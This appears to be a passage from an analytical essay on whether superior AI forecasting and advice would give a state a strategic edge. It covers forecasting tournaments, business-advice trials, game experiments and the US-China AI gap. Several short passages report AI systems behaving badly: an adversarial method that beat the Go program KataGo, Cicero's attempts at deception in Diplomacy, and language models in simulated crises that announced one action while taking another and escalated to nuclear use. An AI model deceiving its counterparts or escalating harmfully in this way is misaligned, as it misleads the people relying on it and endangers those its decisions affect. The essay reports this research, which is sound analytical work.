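If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, the mid-2025 score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and the score of −0.26 a year later means they gave it 69.8%. The professionals' lead therefore went from substantial to negligible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 difference was far too small to distinguish from luck.

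Part of this result comes from combining the bots' forecasts. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four still did. But combining more bots did not produce a better score, since all 274 of the summer's bots together scored −12.08.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots did slightly worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better on numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. These groups of questions are small, so the pattern may be due to chance.

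The margin of error in spring was about 3.6 points either way. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 830 similar questions. A lead of 5 points is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 73.6% instead of 70%. A lead that size would have been visible in a single season, so neither team can have been far ahead.

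The Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, has produced similar results. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. By November Alexander was citing the cup as a case in which AI equals or beats the best people. Luck can greatly affect rankings based on about fifty questions, so the number of bots near the top is better evidence of AI's forecasting ability than who wins.

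### Whether AI will pull far ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They think most of the error that good human forecasters still make is irreducible.

Parity with humans is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also occur if fast-improving bots were passing the human level on their way to much better forecasts. The bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year, and a trend that steep would not usually stop at the human level by coincidence. It might stop there if the remaining error is irreducible, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is too small to support either explanation.

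Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of human forecasters on geopolitical questions. Astral Codex Ten calls this a good test case and expects strong evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two. The test needs a numerical threshold for "meaningfully". In the Good Judgment Project, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, which people regard as impressive. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI systems beat teams of superforecasters by a similar margin on several hundred new geopolitical questions over more than one season, with the superforecasters free to talk, update their forecasts and search the internet. If AI forecasting accuracy instead stayed level for two years while AI models kept improving at other work, that would be good evidence for a limit.

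Questions about Tesla's deliveries or share prices shouldn't count in this test, because the prediction concerns geopolitics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a small start. It lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, so anyone can compare them as the outcomes become known. Comparing human and AI forecasts will become harder as more professionals use AI in their research, because if the humans do better, that may be partly due to the AI they used.

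AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He cites, for example, the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. A government that used AI forecasters to plan for an AI race would be relying on them on a subject they have predicted unusually badly.

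### Thirty-five dollars and two million

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if all the bets had been fair, the chance of such a gain would have been at most 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy.

Alexander asked whether the system could do it again. A second run at the same rate would have produced more than 100 billion dollars. The founder said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money and his system had already taken it. Others with similar systems had also begun to compete for what was left.

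Barney's argument about the oil field predicts this result, since rivals had learned to spot the same bargains. The founder still has the 2 million dollars but has lost much of his advantage. Each market was also small. According to Alexander, a skilled bettor can often stake only a few thousand dollars before the price reaches the right level. The system gained so much because it could search hundreds of markets a week, most of which nobody had examined carefully.

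States might keep a forecasting advantage for longer than a bettor can, because a foreign ministry can hide its forecasts, while a bet moves a public price that rivals can learn from. But a rival can buy or build a similar system without seeing those forecasts. A government also can't look for hundreds of small, neglected disputes each week and bet on every one.

### Why advice is harder than prediction

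Like Poast, de Neufville thinks a single probability is little help to decision-makers, who need to know what would make an event more or less likely. That requires conditional and causal forecasts, where AI systems have a much weaker record.

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The models seemed to misunderstand the conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was improving gradually but was probably still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters. They expected better measurements within a few months.

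Companies already sell conditional forecasts in bulk. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) presents 100,000 forecasts by the company Mantic, covering the revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios. Mantic forecast each figure twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't. Mantic's model is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast.

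By the end of 2027 each scenario will either have happened or not, so analysts will be able to score about half of these forecasts. But a manager wants to know the difference between the two forecasts in a pair, such as how much a blockade would cost the company, and nobody will be able to observe that difference.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead about causes, as in the earlier example of reinforced borders, but comparing similar crises can correct the mistake. Suppose half of all border crises are dangerous and half are mild, and sending troops has these effects:

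| Crisis | Chance of attack with troops | Chance of attack without troops |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45% | 60% |
| Mild | 5% | 8% |

Troops lower the risk of attack in both dangerous and mild crises. But if governments send them to 80% of the dangerous crises and only 10% of the mild ones, attacks follow in 41% of the crises with troops and 17% of those without. Comparing crises that are equally dangerous correctly shows that sending troops everywhere would cut the average risk from 34% to 25%.

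Alexander reports that researchers hope to get causal forecasts from AI by making many such comparisons. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the rival has called up reserves, give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. An AI system could forecast all of them, which no human team would do. The method fails if the list leaves out something important. For example, if governments send troops because of secret reports of danger that the system hasn't seen, it will still mistake the effect of the danger for the effect of the troops.

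The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival empires. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as whether a city has a wall, and replay it from that point many times. With 1,000 replays of each version, they could measure how much the wall changes the chance of losing the city, to within about 4 percentage points. They could then compare an AI system's forecast with the measured effect, which is impossible in real politics.

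Freeciv is much simpler than the world, so a good score there wouldn't prove that a system can advise a government. Alexander thinks, more modestly, that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts may be similar in the game and in reality. A bad score would be more informative, because a system that can't work out the effect of a wall in a game with fixed rules is unlikely to know the effect of sanctions.

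In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Ben Recht (2026), who teaches a university course on forecasting, doubts that accurate prediction is evidence of understanding. He says one can prove mathematically that good prediction doesn't require it. In the methods he discusses, a program records its past errors and chooses each new probability to cancel them. It can become well calibrated without any theory of what causes the events. Such a program might predict a rival's moves for years without helping a minister work out how to change them.

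People may also refuse good advice. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His political allies had put much of their money and energy into this goal. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that they were probably not good at this kind of question. His argument was reasonable, since their records come mostly from simpler, short-term questions. But he admits that he had just been writing that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and that he rejected the forecasters the first time they challenged his views.

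Harford adds that a forecasting exercise can be useful even if nobody remembers the forecast, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. A minister who gets a probability from an AI in five minutes misses that discussion.

### Advice to businesses

Researchers can measure the value of advice directly by giving it to some businesses at random and comparing the results. In the best-known trial of this kind, run in Kenya in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Some could ask an AI mentor anything about their business over WhatsApp. The mentor was based on GPT-4, then the leading model. The other owners got a standard business guide. The researchers tracked both groups' sales and profits for about five months.

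On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect. But among businesses that had been doing better than most before the trial, those with the mentor performed about 15% better than those without it. Among the weaker businesses, those with the mentor did about 8% worse. An early draft gave these figures as 20% and 10%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers think the difference came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Weaker businesses tended to adopt generic ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% price cut halves its profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to earn what it did before. An owner who knows the customers well may see that sales won't double and ignore the suggestion.

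In Kenya, AI advice seems to have helped people with good judgement rather than made up for poor judgement. If the same holds for governments, a capable state would gain more from an AI adviser than a badly run one, and a leader who picks the most flattering of several plans might do worse with an adviser than without one. However, these results came from a model that is now more than three years old, and a better AI mentor would prompt the owner for the shop's margins before suggesting a lower price.

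Some later trials found benefits, though most did not measure whether a business earned more. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 Procter & Gamble employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on ideas for real product problems. Expert judges rated the proposals of people working alone with AI about as highly as those of pairs without it. Nobody sold the products, so the trial tested the quality of the ideas and not of a strategy.

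AI advice made predictions worse in an experiment that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in Harvard Business Review in 2025. They asked more than 300 managers to predict the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some managers then discussed the question with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and all could revise their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and ended up less accurate. Those who talked with colleagues became more cautious. The experiment covered one share over one period, so it doesn't establish that chatbots usually mislead managers, but it suggests that talking with colleagues can raise doubts that consulting a chatbot doesn't.

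An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with a good assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no probabilities. Oddly, the gain was similar when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events usually happen. Perhaps people benefited from thinking through the question with an assistant that gave counterarguments, even when its numbers were poor.

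The largest reported business gains come from teaching firms how to use AI, rather than from advice given by AI. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report a trial with 515 start-ups. They showed a random group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups in that group found 44% more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The highest-earning firms accounted for much of the gain, so a typical start-up benefited far less. The advice worked by helping people produce more, without requiring firms to outguess a competitor.

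### Diplomacy and other games of strategy

Small businesses rarely face a single rival who studies their every move, so games are a better test of that part of the claim. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to keep winning, but any player can break a promise.

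Cicero, an AI system that Meta entered in an online league for the board game Diplomacy in 2022, is the closest thing to an AI statesman that anyone has tested against people under controlled conditions. It combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

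Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics. In two dozen further games that Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), it consistently outplayed its human opponents but was poor at deceiving and persuading them. Bismarck depended much more on what he could get Napoleon III or the Italians to believe. Today's language models write far more persuasively than Cicero did, so newer systems may not share its weakness.

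Some of the same researchers then turned Cicero into an adviser. In a very small trial of about a dozen games, it suggested moves and messages to human players, who could ignore them. The advice helped novices to compete with experienced players and sometimes to beat them. This is the opposite of the Kenyan result. A likely reason is that Cicero was trained specifically for Diplomacy, which has fixed rules and a small map, while the mentor in Kenya had only the information that the owners typed.

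The opponents in these games had little chance to adapt. People in the online league did not know that one player was a machine, and each game started afresh. The board game Go shows what can happen when opponents have time to study a superhuman player. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. The program found a way of surrounding KataGo's stones that KataGo regularly misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a similar system without computer help during play. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but researchers then found new versions that still worked.

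In 2026 the political scientist Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own, and it could announce one action and take another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. An opponent that had studied its behaviour only in the games without a time limit would not have predicted this escalation.

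## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases on accuracy, belief, ability to act and the rival's response.

| Case | Better forecast? | Believed? | Able to act? | Rival adapted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bismarck's wars, 1864–71 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too late | Prussia fought its enemies one at a time |
| Bismarck's alliances, 1871–90 | Mostly | Until his dismissal | Yes | After 1890 | France isolated for about 20 years |
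| Warnings of the German attack, 1941 | Yes | No | Partly | No need | About 1,200 Soviet aircraft lost on the first day |
| Sorge's report on Japan, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | More troops to defend Moscow |
| Soviet political spying, Cold War | Better informed, but often wrong | If it suited the leaders | Partly | Partly | Little effect on the war's course |
| East German industrial spying | Not a forecast | Mostly | Partly | Not much | A small part of the productivity gap closed |
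| US satellite counts | Yes, from 1961 | Mostly | Yes | Moscow had satellites too | Arms control, which helped both sides |
| US estimates of the Soviet economy | Fairly good from the 1960s | Partly | Partly | Moscow already knew | Some pressure through export controls |
| Tournament methods in US agencies | Yes, when well combined | Rarely used | Unknown | Unknown | No known change in policy |
| Warning of the 2022 invasion | Right about the attack, wrong about Kyiv | By some | Partly | By 2024 | Aircraft saved, faster sanctions |
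| Shell, 1972–73 | Yes | By some managers | Partly | Within about a year | Some gain, size unknown |
| Kodak, 1978–2012 | Yes | Yes | Not profitably | Yes | Bankruptcy |
| Japan's memory chips | Broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A lead that Japan lost in the 1990s |
| China's rare earths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Strong leverage in 2025 |
| China's advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes, with export controls | Continued dependence |
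| AI betting system on Kalshi | Yes | Yes | In small markets | Within months | $2 million, but no repeat |
| AI mentor in Kenya | Not measured | Selectively | Stronger businesses | Not measured | No average gain |

### What the successes shared

In the clearest successes, the side with the better forecast already had the means to act on it. Bismarck had a large, fast army, and Stalin had divisions in Siberia and a railway to move them. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. Ukraine could move its aircraft within a week, but its allies could not build up artillery shell production in four months. The oil company Shell had 13 months' notice and needed five years to bring a new facility into service. Kodak had more than twenty years' notice but could not find a digital business as profitable as film.

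Forecasts also mattered more when the decision was close. Stalin hesitated before approving the invasion of South Korea, so a forecast of a 30% chance of American intervention might have stopped him. In 2022 the doubtful allies agreed to plan for an invasion because planning required little of them. It is less clear whether Sorge's report made a difference, since Stalin might have moved the troops from Siberia anyway.

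The leader also had to listen, and whether he did often had little to do with the quality of the forecast. Stalin rejected Sorge's warning about Germany and believed his report about Japan a few months later. Bismarck's judgement was as good under Wilhelm II as under Wilhelm I, but only Wilhelm I trusted it.

Finally, the gains lasted only until rivals could copy or cancel them. Austria had no time to adapt in a seven-week war, and nobody can open a mine and a refinery in a few months, but the Kalshi bettor's competitors needed only a similar computer program.

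The cases differ in whose loss, if anyone's, paid for the gain. Prussia's gain was Austria's loss, whereas satellite photographs made both superpowers safer.

These patterns come from cases that people remember, so they can't show how often a forecasting edge works. Historians write about Sorge partly because Moscow held. An equally accurate report that changed nothing may still be unnoticed in an archive. It is also easy to conclude afterwards that a decision could have gone either way.

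### Many small contests or a few large ones

Even an edge that meets all these conditions may be small. A simple model shows what a small edge can achieve when two rivals compete repeatedly. One side starts with only a third of all resources but has better advice, which gives it a 52% chance of winning each contest. Both sides stake one unit per contest and continue until one side has everything.

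Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem. Let *r* be the chance of losing a contest divided by the chance of winning it, here 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.923. A side that starts with *i* of *N* units takes everything with probability:

(1 − *r*ⁱ) ÷ (1 − *r*ᴺ)

The formula adds up how much each starting unit contributes to the chance of final victory. Each unit contributes *r* times as much as the one before it. With three units in play, the first contributes 36 percentage points, the second 33 and the third 31, for a total of 100. A side that starts with one unit therefore has a 36% chance of winning all three. Without an edge, each unit would contribute the same amount, and the chance would be 33%.

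| Chance of winning each contest | Start with 1 of 3 | Start with 10 of 30 | Start with 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 52% | 36% | 61% | above 99.9% |
| 55% | 40% | 87% | above 99.9% |
| 70% | 62% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 90% | 89% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The starting share is the same in every column, but the amount of it at risk in each contest differs. If every contest is for a third of everything, two or three usually settle the rivalry, and luck matters far more than a 2-point edge. If each is for a three-hundredth, luck averages out and the edge decides the result.

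At one contest a week, however, that victory takes about 96 years. With a 52% chance of winning each contest, the better-advised side gains an average of 0.04 units per contest, so it needs about 5,000 contests to win its rival's 200 units. If it starts with 10 of 30 units instead, the rivalry lasts about 200 contests on average, or about four years.

The edge also has to last that long. Suppose the rival copies the better advice after 100 contests, when the better-advised side has gained about 4 units on average. Neither side has an edge after that, so each side's chance of taking everything equals its share of the units. For the side that had the better advice first, that share is about 104 of 300, or just under 35%.

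A small edge is at least hard for a rival to notice. A rival judging only by results would need about 2,500 contests to distinguish a 52% success rate clearly from luck, and by then the better-advised side would typically have doubled its holdings from 100 units to 200. But the better-advised side's own government would find the edge just as hard to see, and might dismiss a good adviser after a run of bad luck.

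A rival that does notice can try to force a few large confrontations. If it succeeds, with 100 units at stake in each, the better-advised side's chance falls from above 99.9% to 36%. In Fearon's account of war, a declining power has a similar reason to fight early. A side that uses better advice to win many small disputes could therefore provoke a large conflict, where that advice helps least.

In the model, wealth also doesn't help anyone win a contest. If the richer side's wealth lowers the better-advised side's success rate from 52% to 48%, the better-advised side's chance of taking everything when it starts with 100 of the 300 units falls to about one in nine million. The contests may also not be independent. An AI adviser that misjudges one kind of bluff may repeat the mistake in hundreds of disputes, much as KataGo kept misjudging the same attack, and a rival who finds the flaw can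 exploit it each time.

Patent disputes, trade deals and attempts to recruit scientists are fairly close to a series of many small contests, unlike the wars and crises in the table. Bismarck, for example, fought three wars in seven years, and losing any of them might have ended his career.

### Small gains in growth

An economy can pull ahead of its rival by growing faster, without taking resources from it. If better advice helps one economy gain 0.2% a year relative to its rival, the gain compounds to about 8% over 40 years (1.002⁴⁰ ≈ 1.08). A relative gain of 1% a year compounds to about 49%.

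An economy half its rival's size has to double relative to the rival to draw level. If its relative gain each year is *g*, that takes:

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years

With a growth advantage of 1 percentage point a year, catching up with the rival would take about 70 years, and with 0.2 points it would take nearly 350. The studies of leaders' deaths suggest that a clearly better leader adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth. If all of that were a gain relative to the rival, catching up would take 47 years, longer than almost any leader stays in power. Good forecasts presumably account for only part of the 1.5 points.

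Unlike a bettor's edge, extra growth has a lasting effect even after rivals catch up. If advice adds one percentage point to a country's annual growth for five years and its rival then copies the advice, the country's economy remains about 5% larger than it would have been. This gain is worth having, but it would raise an economy half its rival's size to only about 53% of the rival's size.

### Whether human history can set a limit

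A defender of the virtual Bismarck can object that all these cases compare people with people. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million advisers, each more capable than any statesman, who take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. No ruler has had anything like this. Bismarck outmatched Napoleon III, but both were human and could read the same newspapers. The range of human ability may be too narrow to show what a much larger gap in ability would do.

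Chess supports this objection. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Presumably the people no longer added anything. Someone who had studied only games between human masters could not have predicted this, because even the best masters still lose to one another.

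But the result of a chess game depends only on the players' moves. In politics, harvests, illnesses and the moods of crowds also affect the result, and no forecaster can remove all of the uncertainty they create. In the earlier example of border crises, one analyst already had the best score that anyone, even a superhuman forecaster, could expect with the same information.

In a chaotic system, a large gain in accuracy extends foresight only modestly. If small errors in a political forecast doubled every three months, knowing the present ten times more accurately would let someone see about ten months further ahead, and knowing it a thousand times more accurately would let them see about 30 months further. Nobody has measured this doubling time for politics, but it must vary widely, since specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still good after 25 years.

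This reply limits what an adviser can predict, but not everything an adviser can do. If a crisis has a 30% chance of ending in war and nobody can predict which way it will go, an adviser may still think of an offer that lowers the chance to 10%. A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay made the related point that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so their argument would have to rule out every such strategy. That is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title. In practice, though, the AI would also have to distinguish that strategy from those that only look good, without being able to try them first.

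Persuasion is another possible way around unpredictability. Barak and Edelman doubt that it gives intelligence much power, noting that being cleverer than a dog doesn't help much in talking it out of a bone. Adults usually get their way with dogs, mainly because they control the food and the door. The people in Amodei's comparison with mice would similarly rely heavily on traps and poison, which have not eliminated mice from most cities.

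The two positions correspond to different rows of the table of repeated contests. If an adviser ten times further ahead produced ten times the edge, its side would win 70% of contests instead of 52%. That side would almost certainly win a rivalry it started with 10 of 30 units, and would have a 62% chance even if it started with 1 of 3. If irreducible uncertainty limited its win rate to 55%, those chances would be 87% and 40%. We can't tell from the historical cases which position is closer to the truth. They do suggest that a side with a far better adviser could still have a serious chance of losing when there are only a few very large contests.

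A superhuman adviser would also find it harder to establish trust. An ordinary expert can usually see why a modest improvement on existing policy makes sense, but the advice that best demonstrated the adviser's superior judgment might look like a mistake.

### How long a lead in AI models lasts

A government with the best AI adviser would also have to worry about how soon its rival gets one as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. On this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In early 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone could download were about four months behind the best closed ones.

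Reports from later in the year differ on the trend. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models. By October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

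The percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single series. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) had already reported a gap of only 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. A small difference in test scores may hide a large difference in a skill that matters to a government, such as finding weaknesses in software. Bauschard reasonably asks which capabilities people mean when they say a country leads. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released.

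Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. They can reconstruct a rival's methods from public information, hire its researchers, or train their own models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Distillation may cut the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Even a company that learns a new method immediately may need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moves on. Epoch AI therefore thinks it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years.

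Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones, so stopping a single competitor would not be enough. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that theft or distillation could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight.

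If two countries improve at the same speed, the one that is a few months ahead always has the better adviser. The value of that lead depends on how fast advice is improving. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the best bots on Metaculus gained about 19 points against professional forecasters. At that pace, a six-month lag means a gap of nearly 10 points, equivalent to giving 64% instead of 70% to something that happens. If forecasts then stop improving because the remaining uncertainty can't be reduced, the follower will catch up in accuracy even if it stays six months behind in everything else.

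### Gains that don't come from advice

An AI lead could change the balance of power in other ways, even if the AI never gave a minister good advice. One way to separate these gains from those of forecasting is to ask which would remain if the leading country couldn't predict its rival's behaviour at all. A better missile would keep most of its value, but a well-timed ultimatum would not.

Software security is a recent example. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Those repairs remain useful after other countries have equally good models. A hostile government with the same tool could have used the bugs to break into computers before they were fixed. Anthropic expects that armies could field some new AI capabilities, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within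 weeks. A six-month lead in such weapons might matter a great deal.

Computing power also helps much more with work than with advice. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead he measures in years instead of months. With equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. Those extra workers could do far more programming, but they wouldn't make advice nine times better. Suppose half of the variance in the forecasting errors of each copy of a model comes from mistakes that all copies share. Averaging the forecasts of 90 copies instead of 10 then reduces the variance of the error by only about 8%.

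Research falls between these extremes. Parrack suggests that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because not all research can be done in parallel. According to Amodei, AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI is helping with the research. If this helps the leader more than its rivals, its lead could grow.

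Barak and Edelman note that the scientific revolution transformed what people could produce and measure, although human brains had not improved since the Stone Age. People became more powerful mostly by accumulating knowledge and tools. AI that speeds up research and production would add directly to both, and its effect on growth could be far larger than any effect found in the studies of leaders. If AI gave a country with an economy half its rival's size a relative gain of 10% a year, that country would catch up in about seven years, compared with about 70 years at 1%.

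The country with the best models may not gain the most from them. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services. Good advice could help a government do this, for example on which ports or power plants to automate first, but the government would still need the engineers, electricity and machines to do the work.
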